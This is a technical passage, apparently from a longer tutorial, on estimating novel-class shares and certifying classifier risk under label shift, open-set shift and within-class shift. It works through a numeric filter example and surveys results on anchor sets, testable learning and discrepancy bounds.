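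There is also no general test of irreducibility. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, point out that the condition concerns an unobserved component mixed in an unknown proportion. They contrast it with their own assumption that certain pairs of measurements are independent within each component. Once their method has proposed a candidate component, they can check on held-out data whether those measurements are independent within it. In our example, every row of the table predicts the same target inputs, so no test on those inputs can distinguish the irreducible row from the others.

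### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a region A that contains some known items but no novel ones. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) defines it with a margin γ, requiring H(A) ≥ γ and G(A) = 0. Every target item in the region is then a known one, so F(A) = κH(A), and the known share κ is exactly F(A)/H(A). In Sanderson and Scott's example of handwritten digits, a sloppy 4 may look like a 9, but some 4s are too clear to be any other digit.

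The condition implies irreducibility, because if G contained a share of H, G would put probability on the anchor set, which the condition rules out. It is strictly stronger than irreducibility, because two normal distributions with equal variances and different means are irreducible, but both have positive density on the whole line, so neither has an anchor set.

With an anchor set, the estimator of Blanchard, Lee and Scott does have a rate. Scott proved in 2015 that for large enough samples its error is at most

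C(√(ln n/n) + √(ln m/m))

with probability at least 1 − 2/n − 2/m, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. The constant C depends on the unknown distributions, so the theorem doesn't provide a number for a certificate.

A tester who can name the anchor set doesn't need the theorem. Suppose we know, in the two-value example, that novel items never take the second value. If 1,750 of 5,000 target items and 500 of 1,000 source items take that value, one-sided Hoeffding limits give F(A) ≥ 0.331 for the target and H(A) ≤ 0.543 for the source, with total failure probability 0.05. The known share is then at least 0.609, so the novel share is at most 39.1%. A risk certificate needs this kind of upper limit. The anchor set must also hold enough of the data. If it held 1.4% of the target items and 2% of the source items, the ratio would still be 0.7, but the lower limit on F(A) would be below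 zero and the upper limit on the novel share would be 100%.

The tester can use source data to check that known items reach the region, but has no labelled novel items to check that novel items avoid it. If any of them reach it, F(A)/H(A) is too high, and the supposed maximum novel share may be too low.

### A score instead of a region

Ramaswamy and colleagues extend the anchor set from regions to scores. Their condition requires a function h, from a limited class, that satisfies

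E_G[h] ≤ inf h + β ≤ E_H[h] − α.

The average score of novel items must be within a tolerance β of the lowest possible score, and the average score of known items must exceed that level by at least a margin α. A function that equals 1 on an anchor set and 0 elsewhere meets the condition with β = 0 and α = γ. This condition is called separability, but it is unrelated to whether the confusion matrix is invertible.

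A positive tolerance allows novel items to resemble known ones slightly. If G contains a share g of H, its average score is at least g(α + β) above the minimum, so g can be at most β/(α + β). With a margin of α = 0.5 and a tolerance of β = 0.05, up to 9% of the novel class could be indistinguishable from known items.

The method estimates λ = 1/(1 − κ), the reciprocal of the novel share. For each candidate λ, it computes what G would have to be and measures the distance from the result to the nearest valid distribution. This distance is zero up to the true λ and, under the condition with β = 0, positive beyond it. The estimate is the λ at which the measured distance passes a threshold. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, except for a bias of up to βλ/α that doesn't shrink.

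Unlike Scott's bound, this one has explicit constants, but they are very large. The two-value example has a margin of 0.5 and no tolerance if the true novel share is 30%. For a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem for the threshold method requires more than 28,000 items in each sample, and guaranteeing an error in λ of at most 10% would take over 100 million. The condition can't be tested, because it involves the average score of novel items.

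### When novel items resemble known ones everywhere

Irreducibility is plausible for clear and sloppy handwriting, but *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes three applications where it fails.

- A radiation detector looks for caesium-137 against an unknown background. The background usually covers a wider range of energies, including all those that caesium emits.
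- A company wants to know what share of a population will buy its product, and has data on past buyers. No set of customer features makes a purchase certain, so non-buyers resemble even the most typical buyers.
- A health agency estimates how many people will report a condition such as smoking. If people with every combination of features sometimes conceal it, the ones who don't report it resemble the ones who do.

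Zhu and colleagues describe what these cases share using the probability that a target item with a given input belongs to the known part. The highest value of this probability over all inputs is κ/κ*, so irreducibility means that for some inputs an item almost certainly belongs to the known part. In the second row of the table, where κ is 0.4 and κ* is 0.7, the highest probability is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57.

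Their method needs outside knowledge of this probability. The user supplies a function that is never below it and equals its highest value somewhere in a region of known items. The method keeps each target item with the probability the function gives, estimates the known share of the kept items with any standard estimator, and multiplies the result by the fraction kept. This removes some of the novel items that resemble known ones. If the function is exact on the second value, the example gives 0.57 × 0.7 = 0.4, which is correct. The error then shrinks at the same rate as under Scott's anchor-set theorem, again with an unspecified constant.

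Zhu and colleagues combined this with four existing estimators and tested it on simulated gamma spectra with 50,000 readings per sample, on synthetic data, and on standard classification datasets altered so that irreducibility fails. With one of these estimators, the kernel method of Ramaswamy and colleagues, the average error on the gamma spectra fell from 0.163 to 0.042. Across all the datasets, the average error fell in 38 of 40 comparisons. Without the correction, nearly all the estimates of the known share were too high on average.

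If the supplied function is too high everywhere, the corrected estimate still overstates κ, though by no more than before. A certificate needs a limit in the other direction, and the same reasoning provides one. Suppose an expert can guarantee that at least a fraction r of the target items in region A are known. The known items in A make up κH(A) of the target, and this is at least rF(A), so

κ ≥ rF(A)/H(A).

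An anchor set is the special case r = 1. If r is 0.8 in the example, the known share is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 0.487 after allowing for sampling error as above, so the novel share is at most 0.513. The guarantee about r can't come from the source data, so it is an assumption unless somebody labels target items in the region.

### Several known classes: open-set label shift

In open-set label shift, the target contains K known classes and a novel one. The known classes keep their input distributions, but their proportions may change. These proportions are still ambiguous, because Liu and colleagues show that multiplying every known share by the same factor below 1 and moving the removed items into the novel class leaves the target distribution unchanged.

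Sanderson and Scott separately estimate the largest share of the target that each known class could make up, and assign the remainder to the novel class. This requires that no mixture of the other classes, including the novel one, contains a share of the class being estimated. Checking the classes in pairs is not enough. For example, suppose three classes are normally distributed with variance 1 and means −1, 0 and 1, and the class at −1 is novel. No class contains a share of any other single class, but an equal mixture of the outer two contains up to 61% of the middle one. If the target is that mixture, the method assigns 61% of it to the middle class and 50% to the class at 1. The estimated novel share is then −11%, while the true share is 50%.

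They also show how to estimate the error on the novel class for a classifier that can answer "none of these". Novel items that receive one of the known labels are mistakes, and their share of the target is

(target items given a known label) − Σ_j q_j · (members of class j given a known label),

where the first term is a share of the target, each term in brackets in the sum is a share of its class, and q_j is class j's share of the target. Suppose the classifier rejects 20% of target items and 5% of each known class. If known items make up 80% of the target, the undetected novel items make up 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 4% of it. If known items make up only 40%, the figure is 42%. An error in the estimated novel share therefore carries over into the estimated risk.

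In 2022, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton gave two conditions, either of which makes the problem solvable under label shift. The first, strong positivity, in effect requires each known class to have some inputs that no other class, known or novel, can produce. The second requires the novel class to share no inputs with the known classes. Their method, PULSE, estimates the class proportions and classifies the target items. Liu and colleagues object that such conditions are hard to enforce in practice, that normal distributions violate them, and that PULSE provides no confidence intervals.

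The alternative of Liu and colleagues allows the novel class to overlap the known ones but restricts the shape of its distribution. They assume that the density of every class, including the novel one, has the form

f_k(x) = f₀(x) · exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x)),

where f₀ is the unspecified density of one known class, φ is a list of features that the user chooses, and α_k and β_k are unknown numbers. Normal distributions with a common covariance matrix fit this form with φ(x) = x. The form usually makes the shares identifiable because a mixture of two such densities doesn't itself have the form, so a novel class can't contain a hidden share of a known one. This needs inputs with enough possible values. In the two-value example, every G with two positive probabilities has the required form, and the ambiguity remains.

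They tested the method on simulated normal distributions with three known classes and a novel class that made up 40% of the target. With 1,200 training items and 1,200 target items, the typical error in the estimated novel share was 0.04, compared with about 0.10 for PULSE. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals for the class shares contained the true values 93.3% to 95.1% of the time. A second test used data on 2,000 mobile phones in four price bands, with the most expensive band as the novel class:

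| Class | True share | Liu and colleagues, with 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 0.20 | 0.207 (0.185 to 0.230) | 0.112 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.188 (0.166 to 0.210) | 0.133 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.191 (0.170 to 0.214) | 0.368 |
| Highest price (novel) | 0.40 | 0.414 (0.387 to 0.442) | 0.388 |

PULSE estimated the novel share closely but confused the known classes with one another, and its classifier was right on 78.9% of items, compared with 94.5%. The intervals are valid only in the limit of large samples, and only if the novel class has the assumed form, so the upper end of 0.442 can't by itself serve as the cap that a certificate needs. There are no labelled novel items on which to check that form. Good results on one real dataset and on simulated data that satisfy the model don't establish the intervals' failure probability for another novel class.

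### When the known classes change as well

In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (December 2025), Chaudhari, Wald and Saria prove that strong positivity is no longer sufficient when the known classes' input distributions change between source and target. For any algorithm, there is a problem that satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier, but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 0.5.

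Suppose nearly all target items are split evenly between two regions, left and right, that contain no source data. The items on the left might belong to a known class that has changed while those on the right are novel, or the reverse. Both possibilities produce the same source and target data, so no algorithm can be right in both cases. Under label shift, the known classes couldn't have moved into either region, so all these items would have to be novel.

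Chaudhari and colleagues replace label shift with two assumptions. The novel class shares no inputs with the known classes, and the known classes in the target produce only inputs that the source could also have produced. With unlimited data, any target input that the source could never produce must therefore belong to the novel class, but in a finite sample, an unfamiliar input may be a rare example of a known class.

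Their method, CoLOR, trains a detector to flag a chosen share of the target as novel while flagging as few source items as possible. It repeats this for several target shares and keeps the detector that flags the most target items while flagging at most 1% of source items. They analyse a simplified version for normally distributed data with more dimensions than examples and a small novel class. Under further conditions on the size of the shift, the detector ranks a random novel item above a random known one with probability over 0.9, while a standard classifier trained to distinguish source from target does worse than chance.

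CoLOR was also tested on images of scenes, small photographs and product reviews, in which novel classes averaged 7%, 16% and 7% of the target. The known classes were changed by varying the mix of subtypes in the images and the share of positive reviews. These changes substantially weakened the existing detectors, and CoLOR outperformed them, including when the novel class was small.

A good ranking doesn't bound the novel share, though. The detector wrongly flags 1% of source items, but it may flag a larger fraction of the known items in the target if rare subtypes have become common there. The source sample then no longer represents H, so the bound κ ≤ F(A)/H(A) isn't valid and the tester loses even the certified minimum.

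### Assuming a cap on the novel share

A tester who can't justify a restriction on the novel class can assume a limit on its size. Let ν be the novel share and U an upper limit on the classifier's risk on the known part. Since the risk on novel items is at most 1,

target risk ≤ (1 − ν)U + ν.

The right-hand side increases with ν. If ν is at most ε, the target risk is therefore at most

(1 − ε)U + ε.

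For the filter, the bound for any mixture gives U = 0.243. If at most 5% of target items are novel, the certificate rises to 0.95 × 0.243 + 0.05 = 0.281, whatever those items look like.

The tighter certificate of 0.109 uses the share of target items that the filter flags, and the target now includes novel items. If the filter flags none of them, they lower the flagged share, and the estimated share of positives among known items is too low. When 20% of the target is flagged and 5% is novel, the flagged share among known items could be as high as 0.20/0.95 = 21.1%, which raises the estimated share of positives among them from 23.1% to 24.4%. The effect is much larger for the weaker filter from the section on estimation, which flags 50% of positives and 40% of negatives. With that filter, a flagged share of 42% would normally mean that 20% of items are positive, but if 5% of the target is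 novel and unflagged, as many as 42% of known items could be positive.

The operator must therefore widen the interval for the flagged share before using it. If the interval for the whole target runs from l to h, the one for the known part runs from

(l − ε)/(1 − ε) to h/(1 − ε),

cut off at 0 and 1. The lower end covers the case in which the filter flags every novel item, and the upper end the case in which it flags none. With ε = 0.05, the filter's interval widens from 0.178–0.222 to 0.135–0.234. The joint bound on the known part rises from 0.109 to 0.112, and the certificate for the whole target is 0.95 × 0.112 + 0.05 = 0.157.

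| Assumed cap on the novel share | Any mixture of known classes | Using the widened flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.243 | 0.109 |
| 1% | 0.251 | 0.119 |
| 5% | 0.281 | 0.157 |
| 10% | 0.319 | 0.204 |
| 20% | 0.394 | 0.299 |

For more than two classes, the linear program from the previous section needs one extra unknown per output, v_i, for the share of target items that are novel and receive label i. These unknowns are non-negative and add up to at most ε. In the constraint on the predicted shares, the sum for output i now includes v_i, and the risk includes the total of all the v_i, so no separate widening step is needed.

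As with the earlier cap on the share of positives, δ doesn't include the chance that the cap is wrong. If the cap comes from a named anchor set, its two intervals need their own part of δ, and the claim that novel items avoid the region remains an assumption. The certified minimum from earlier can show only that a cap is too low. If a filter flagged 90% of the target, at least 24% of the items would have to be novel, which would rule out a cap of 5%. The 20% that the operator observed doesn't rule out any cap.

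## Classes that never overlap, and methods that may refuse

Some methods for novel classes assume that the novel class shares no inputs with the known ones. If no two classes share an input, the classes are disjoint and the input determines the label. This is the third condition that researchers call separability. Disjointness is a property of the inputs, so it doesn't guarantee an invertible confusion matrix, which is a property of one classifier's outputs. A classifier that flags items at random has a singular matrix even if the classes are disjoint, and a matrix can be invertible even if the classes overlap. Disjointness is also a stronger condition than having an anchor set, which requires only one region to be free of the other class.

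Whether classes overlap depends on which inputs are recorded. If the only input is whether a patient coughs, ill and healthy patients overlap heavily. Adding an X-ray reduces the overlap but may not remove it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises earlier theories for treating the label as a function of the input, since noisy labels and unrecorded causes are common.

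### When label shift is also covariate shift

Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the probabilities of input x among positives and negatives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item with input x is positive is

πp₁(x) / (πp₁(x) + (1 − π)p₀(x)).

When the classes are disjoint, either p₁(x) or p₀(x) is zero at every input that occurs, so the fraction is 0 or 1 whatever the value of π, as long as both classes are present. Changing the mixture therefore leaves the label probability at each input unchanged, which is the definition of covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that one case can count as both label shift and covariate shift, because the usual definition of covariate shift places no condition on the distribution of inputs within each class.

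When classes overlap, the probability that an input is positive can depend on the class mixture. If an input is equally likely under both classes, p₁ and p₀ cancel and the fraction equals π. The input then has probability 0.5 of being positive in a source with 50% positives and 0.1 in a target with 10% positives. Because this probability changes, covariate shift fails even though label shift holds.

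Covariate shift doesn't imply label shift, even when the classes never overlap. In the earlier example of an epidemic with milder cases, every input may keep its label even though label shift fails. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) gives conditions under which nobody can distinguish the two kinds of shift from data alone.

### What disjointness leaves open

If the classes never overlap, some rule classifies every example correctly, but our filter still misses 20% of positives. Its certificate under label shift stays at 0.109, because the derivation doesn't depend on whether the classes overlap.

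Without assuming label shift, the operator can learn very little about the filter's risk from its outputs. If 80% of the target were positives of the kind the filter misses, and 20% were negatives of the kind it wrongly flags, the filter would flag 20% of the target, as the operator observed, and be wrong on every item. Each input would still have the same label as in the source, and no kind of item would be more than 20 times as common as it was there. To rule this out, the operator would have to compare the source and target inputs directly.

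The source may also lack inputs that matter in the target. For example, the source negatives might cluster at the lower left of a plot and the positives at the upper right, with a wide gap between them. Either horizontal or vertical position alone would then separate the classes perfectly. If the target items lie at the upper left, a rule based on horizontal position classifies them as negative and one based on vertical position classifies them as positive, and more source data won't show which rule is right.

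*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) analyses problems of this kind, assuming that at least one candidate feature brings target items close to source items and gives nearby items the same label. Unlabelled target data can then help rule out features. For example, if the target items had the usual heights but lay far outside the source's horizontal range, only vertical position would fit the assumption. When the target items are at the upper left, their horizontal and vertical positions both match values seen in the source, so the learner needs some target labels to choose between them.

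### The joint error λ and the negative results of 2010

Theories of learning under shift usually fix a class of rules, such as all thresholds on a score, and measure how well one rule can serve both populations:

λ = the minimum, over rules f in the class, of (source error of f + target error of f).

If the hypothesis class contains a rule that is perfect on both populations, λ is zero. When the labelled classes overlap, λ is positive. Suppose 20% of each class takes one shared input value, and all other inputs reveal the class. In an evenly split source, any rule has an error of at least 0.10, because it must give the shared value a single label. In a target with 10% positives, labelling that value negative gives an error of 0.02. So λ is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, although the rule that attains it has a target error of 0.02.

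Earlier work had shown that a learner can succeed if λ is small and the two input distributions are close, meaning that source and target give similar probabilities to every region where two rules in the class disagree. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift can't replace either condition.

Their example with close distributions uses evenly spaced points on a line. With twelve points, numbered 0 to 11, the source is uniform on the odd points, all negative, and the target is uniform on the even points, all positive. Each point has one label, so covariate shift holds. The rules are thresholds that call everything below them positive, so any two disagree on an interval, and no interval's probability differs by more than 1/6 between source and target. Yet any threshold that is perfect on the source is wrong on at least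 five of the six target points. Here λ is 5/6, and it approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

A second target could have the same even points, all negative. The learner receives identical data for both targets. However it labels the even points, its errors on the two targets add up to 1, so its error on one of them is at least 0.5.

A small λ doesn't help if the distributions are far apart. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with positives below 0.85, negatives from 0.85 to 0.95 and positives above 0.95. All target inputs lie above 0.95, at points that fall between the source points. If they are all positive, λ is 0.10, and if they are all negative, it is 0.05. Again, the learner can't distinguish these cases. Reweighting the source to resemble the target puts nearly all the weight on the positives above 0.95. The resulting threshold is perfect in the first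 case and wrong on every item in the second. Ordinary training, which puts the threshold at 0.85, has the opposite result.

These results don't contradict the certificates for label shift, because in both constructions the target contains only inputs that the source never produces. Label shift rules this out if the source has every class. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability in the source would not change the outcome. A certificate based on class-conditional errors would still handle the first target correctly, because a source sample with no labelled positives gives an upper limit of 1 on the error for positives.

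### Learning with an option to refuse

Computing the distance between the two input distributions can take exponential time, even for simple classes of rules. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) avoid computing it by letting the learner refuse.

1. The user chooses a class of rules, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and usually assumes a form for the source inputs, such as a normal distribution.
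2. The learner receives labelled source items and unlabelled target items.
3. It trains a classifier on the source and tests whether the target inputs resemble the source inputs in the respects that matter for that class of rules.
4. It either rejects or returns the classifier.

The method must satisfy two conditions:

- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner either rejects or returns a classifier whose target error is at most ε. This version requires λ = 0. Otherwise the limit is a multiple of λ, plus ε.
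- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

When λ = 0, soundness gives an error certificate of ε if the learner accepts and 1 if it rejects. The failure probability is for the joint event that the learner accepts and its error exceeds ε, so a learner that rarely accepts could exceed ε most of the times it does. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, but it doesn't require acceptance once the input distribution has changed. With disjoint classes, any change in the mixture changes that distribution. If positives fall from 50% to 23.1%, as in the filter's plug-in estimate, the total variation distance between the input distributions is 0.27, and the learner may reject.

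No test on unlabelled inputs can remove λ from the bound. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source but every label is reversed. The learner gets the same data as it would without any shift, so completeness requires it to accept. Its classifier is right on nearly all of the source, so it is wrong on nearly all of the target. The guarantee still holds, but only because λ is 1. Operators who use the bound have to assume a value for λ, just as they have to assume a cap on the novel share.

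### How the tests work, and what they cost

One test is to find inputs on which the plausible rules disagree. Suppose each item has a single score and some unknown threshold separates the classes perfectly in both populations. If the highest negative score in the source sample is 0.48 and the lowest positive score is 0.50, the threshold lies between them. A classifier that uses 0.49 as its threshold can be wrong only on target items with scores between those two values. If 30 of 5,000 target items fall there, the exact 95% upper limit on the error is 0.0082, whatever the target's class mixture.

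With many inputs, the region of disagreement can cover almost everything. This happens for halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff, when the cutoff is so extreme that the training sample contains only one label. Klivans and colleagues then compare moments, or averages of products of inputs. If the target's moments match the source's, few target items can lie beyond the cutoff either, so a classifier that always gives the common label is safe.

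Matching moments also works for more complicated rules, provided each rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on average in the source. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, the two stay close in the target and the rule still lies between them. The number of moments to match rises steeply with the degree. With 100 inputs, there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4.

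*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks that predict numbers, using squared error instead of the error rate. The table gives running times for d inputs, where M is a limit on the size of the labels.

| Rules | Assumed source inputs | Running time | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, such as normal | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Klivans and colleagues |
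| All halfspaces, λ = 0 | Normal | d^O(log(1/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on ±1 values | d^O(log(s/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, with a condition on the tails of polynomials | Polynomial in d, M and 1/ε | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| A single ReLU neuron | As for sigmoid networks | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^O(1/ε) | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |

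A polynomial number of items can still be very large. For halfspaces through the origin, the test needs Cd⁴/(ε²δ) target items, where C is an unspecified large constant. With ten inputs and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 80 million times C. Some classes require exponentially many items. For convex sets with normally distributed source inputs, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target items once d is large enough, even with λ = 0 and an error tolerance of 0.1.

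### Refusing single items

A learner can also refuse individual items. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner returns a classifier and a selector that accepts or refuses each item. The guarantee limits the probability that a target item is accepted and misclassified, and the probability that the selector refuses a source item. It doesn't limit the share of target items that the selector refuses. If nobody else handles the refused items, a risk certificate has to add an upper bound on that share, which the operator can compute without labels.

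In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that refusing single items is computationally equivalent to refusing a whole sample if the method has to work for every source distribution, even though refusing single items looks harder. When a learner rejects a target sample but would have accepted a source sample, it has detected a difference between the two distributions. Their method turns this into a weak test for single items and applies such tests repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. The selector refuses regions that contain almost only target items. The method uses the original learner's classifier in regions where that learner accepts. The remaining regions contain so few target items that any answer is acceptable there.

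Because of the equivalence, known hardness results also apply to learners that reject whole samples. Without assumptions on the source inputs, even learning halfspaces is as hard as learning DNF formulas (several "and" conditions joined by "or"), a long-standing open problem. Efficient methods therefore need either such assumptions or more information. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that halfspaces can be learned efficiently if, before seeing the target, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

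With uniform source inputs, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduced the time for PQ learning of DNF formulas of size s from about d^√s to d^O(log² s). Their error limit is

λ_target + (λ_source + opt)/η + ε,

where λ_source and λ_target are the two parts of λ, opt is the lowest source error of any rule in the class, and η is the permitted refusal rate on the source. In the example with a shared input value, these are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.10. Allowing the selector to refuse half the source gives a limit of 0.42 plus ε, and allowing it to refuse a tenth gives a limit above 1. The guarantee is much more useful when the classes are disjoint and a rule in the class separates them, because all three terms are then zero.

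### A different error benchmark

The multiple of λ also matters for learners that reject whole samples. A general 2023 theorem by Klivans and colleagues gives a limit of 32λ + ε, which is 3.84 plus ε in the shared-value example. Later work reduced this to λ + opt + ε, or 0.22 plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) then removed opt, which lowers the limit to λ + ε, or 0.12 plus ε.

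The new benchmark, shift multiaccuracy error, is the largest value over rules f in the class of

(share of target items on which h and f disagree) − (source error of f),

where h is the classifier. Both terms are measurable without target labels. The target error of h is at most this number plus λ. To see why, take f to be the rule that attains λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of f plus the share of target items on which h and f disagree, and that share is at most the source error of f plus the benchmark. The two errors of f add up to λ.

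### Certifying a classifier that already exists

These learners certify classifiers that they train themselves, so they can look for one that is easy to certify. The filter's operator has to take the filter as it is. Stavropoulos also gives the standard bound for an arbitrary classifier:

target error ≤ source error + λ + discrepancy.

The discrepancy is the largest amount by which the classifier's disagreement with any rule in the class is greater in the target than in the source. Most classes of rules include the one that flags everything. The filter disagrees with that rule on 80% of target items and 59% of source items, so the discrepancy is at least 0.21. Even with λ = 0 and no sampling error, the bound is at least 0.11 + 0.21 = 0.32. Shift multiaccuracy improves the bound only slightly, because the rule that flags everything is wrong on half the source, which makes the benchmark at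 least 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Under label shift, the filter's certificate was 0.243 for any mixture and 0.109 with the unlabelled data.

Both general bounds are loose partly because they allow for the true rule flagging everything, although the source labels contradict this. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, consider only rules in a neighbourhood of the classifier. They also separate training from testing, so one party can supply a classifier and another can check it on unlabelled target data. Their tests can accept some targets far from the source, as long as the inputs are suitably spread out. But the neighbourhood must contain the true rule. If the classes are disjoint, the true rule disagrees with our filter on about 11% of the source, so the neighbourhood's radius must be at least that large.

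The earlier threshold example shows how such a check can work for an existing classifier. Suppose another filter flags scores above 0.70, while the source labels place the true threshold between 0.48 and 0.50. All the filter's mistakes must have scores between 0.48 and 0.70. If 400 of the 5,000 target items fall in that range, the exact 95% upper limit on the filter's target risk is 0.087. This limit holds for any class mixture, even if the inputs within each class have changed, as long as the same threshold separates the classes in both populations. A source negative with a higher score than a source positive would disprove that assumption, but no number of source labels can confirm it for the target.

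## When the inputs within a class also change

The filter's certificate of 0.109 relies on label shift, which requires positives to look the same in the target as in the source. Suppose instead that the target positives are harder to recognise and the filter misses half of them, while its false-alarm rate stays at 0.02. If 37.5% of the target is positive, the filter flags 0.375 × 0.50 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 20% of the items, the share the operator observed. Missed positives make up 18.75% of the target and false alarms 1.25%, so the true risk is 0.20, nearly twice the certificate.

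The operator gets no warning, because many miss rates are compatible with a flagged share of 20%:

| Target miss rate | Share of positives | Flagged share | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (label shift holds) | 23.1% | 20% | 0.062 |
| 0.35 | 28.6% | 20% | 0.114 |
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 78.3% | 20% | 0.591 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 20% | 0.800 |

The certificate is false once the target miss rate passes about 0.34. The failure probability δ doesn't account for this. If the miss rate is 0.50, nearly every draw of the samples gives a certificate below the true risk, rather than at most 5%. The certificate of 0.243 for any mixture also assumes label shift. It happens to hold at a miss rate of 0.50, but is false above about 0.55.

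Inputs within a class can change for many reasons. For example, a hospital may replace its X-ray machine, or a language model that grades answers may make different mistakes on different models' answers.

### One change, two errors

The higher miss rate makes the estimated risk too low in two ways. First, the miss rate measured on the source is too low for the target. Even with the correct target mixture, 37.5% positive, the estimated risk would be 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.375 = 0.0875, which is 0.1125 too low. Second, the estimated mixture is wrong. The formula for π gives 23.1%, because missing more positives lowers the flagged share just as having fewer positives does. This lowers the estimated risk by another 0.026, to 0.062.

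If b′ and a′ are the miss rate and false-alarm rate in the target, the error in the estimated share of positives is

[(1 − π)(a′ − a) − π(b′ − b)] / (1 − a − b).

Here that is −0.1125/0.78, or −0.144. As with sampling error, a small denominator magnifies the change. For the weaker filter from the section on estimation, whose denominator is 0.10, a rise of 0.05 in the miss rate would move the estimate by 0.19 at the same mixture. The two errors can partly cancel. Extra false alarms raise the flagged share and hence the estimated share of positives, which offsets about a quarter of the error in our filter's risk.

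A decision with a larger margin can tolerate more change. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, use only a system's operating conditions to test whether the system, such as a power grid, becomes unstable too often. They assume that the distribution of a learned summary of those conditions stays the same within stable runs and within unstable runs. When they deliberately violated this assumption, the test's decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin.

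### Allowing for a limited change

A certificate can include an allowance for within-class change. Start with an operator who knows the target mixture. Let P_j and Q_j be the distributions of inputs within class j in the source and the target, and let E_j be the set of inputs that the classifier doesn't assign to class j. The error on class j is then P_j(E_j) in the source and Q_j(E_j) in the target. The total variation distance d_j between P_j and Q_j is the largest difference in the probability they give to any region, so the two errors differ by at most d_j. Averaging over the target mixture gives

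|target risk − Σ_j q_j · e_j| ≤ Σ_j q_j · d_j,

where e_j is still the source error. The risk therefore moves by at most the average change within classes, weighted by the target shares.

If a survey showed that 37.5% of the target was positive, the exact binomial limits would give a certificate of 0.375 × 0.226 + 0.625 × 0.031 = 0.104 under label shift. This certificate is false in the example, where the true risk is 0.20. Allowing for a change of 0.30 among the positives adds 0.375 × 0.30 = 0.1125 and raises the certificate to 0.217, which is above the true risk. The risk rises by the full 0.1125 only if every positive that changes goes from flagged to missed. If the filter still flagged them all, the risk wouldn't change.

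When the mixture is unknown, the operator can widen the intervals for the miss rate and false-alarm rate by the allowance and solve the same linear program as before. With the Hoeffding intervals, the filter's certificate becomes:

| Largest allowed change | Only positives change | Both classes change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| 0.10 | 0.142 | 0.189 |
| 0.20 | 0.189 | 0.222 |
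| 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.270 |

Small allowances for the negatives are expensive because negatives could make up most of the target.

The operator has to assume a value for the allowance, because calculating d_j requires knowing how the inputs of class j are distributed in the target, and unlabelled items don't show which class they belong to. Kouw and Loog make the more general point that one can't verify shift assumptions without target labels. An operator with several older labelled samples could see how much the miss rate varied between them, but would still have to assume that the next change is no larger.

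*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) gives two reasons why the target inputs may not show how inputs and labels have changed together. Sometimes different joint changes produce exactly the same distribution of target inputs, so even unlimited unlabelled data can't distinguish them. In other cases the distributions differ, but too little to detect at the available sample sizes, which the paper calls weak identification.

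### Which changes the target inputs can reveal

With two classes and a filter that only flags items or lets them through, there is one equation and one unknown, so only a flagged share outside the range from 0.02 to 0.80 is evidence against label shift. Adding classes doesn't help by itself, because a classifier with K outputs gives K − 1 independent equations for a mixture with K − 1 unknowns. Both counts are K − 1 because the predicted shares add up to 1, as do the class proportions.

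Scores with more levels than there are classes give spare equations. Suppose our filter also reports whether an item's score is high, medium or low, and flags the first two. The following rates are made up but agree with its miss rate and false-alarm rate:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source positives | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Source negatives | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Target with 23.1% positives, label shift holds | 11.9% | 8.1% | 80% |
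| Target with 37.5% positives, 30% of them fall from high to low | 7.8% | 12.2% | 80% |
| Target with 37.5% positives, 38.5% of them look like negatives | 11.9% | 8.1% | 80% |

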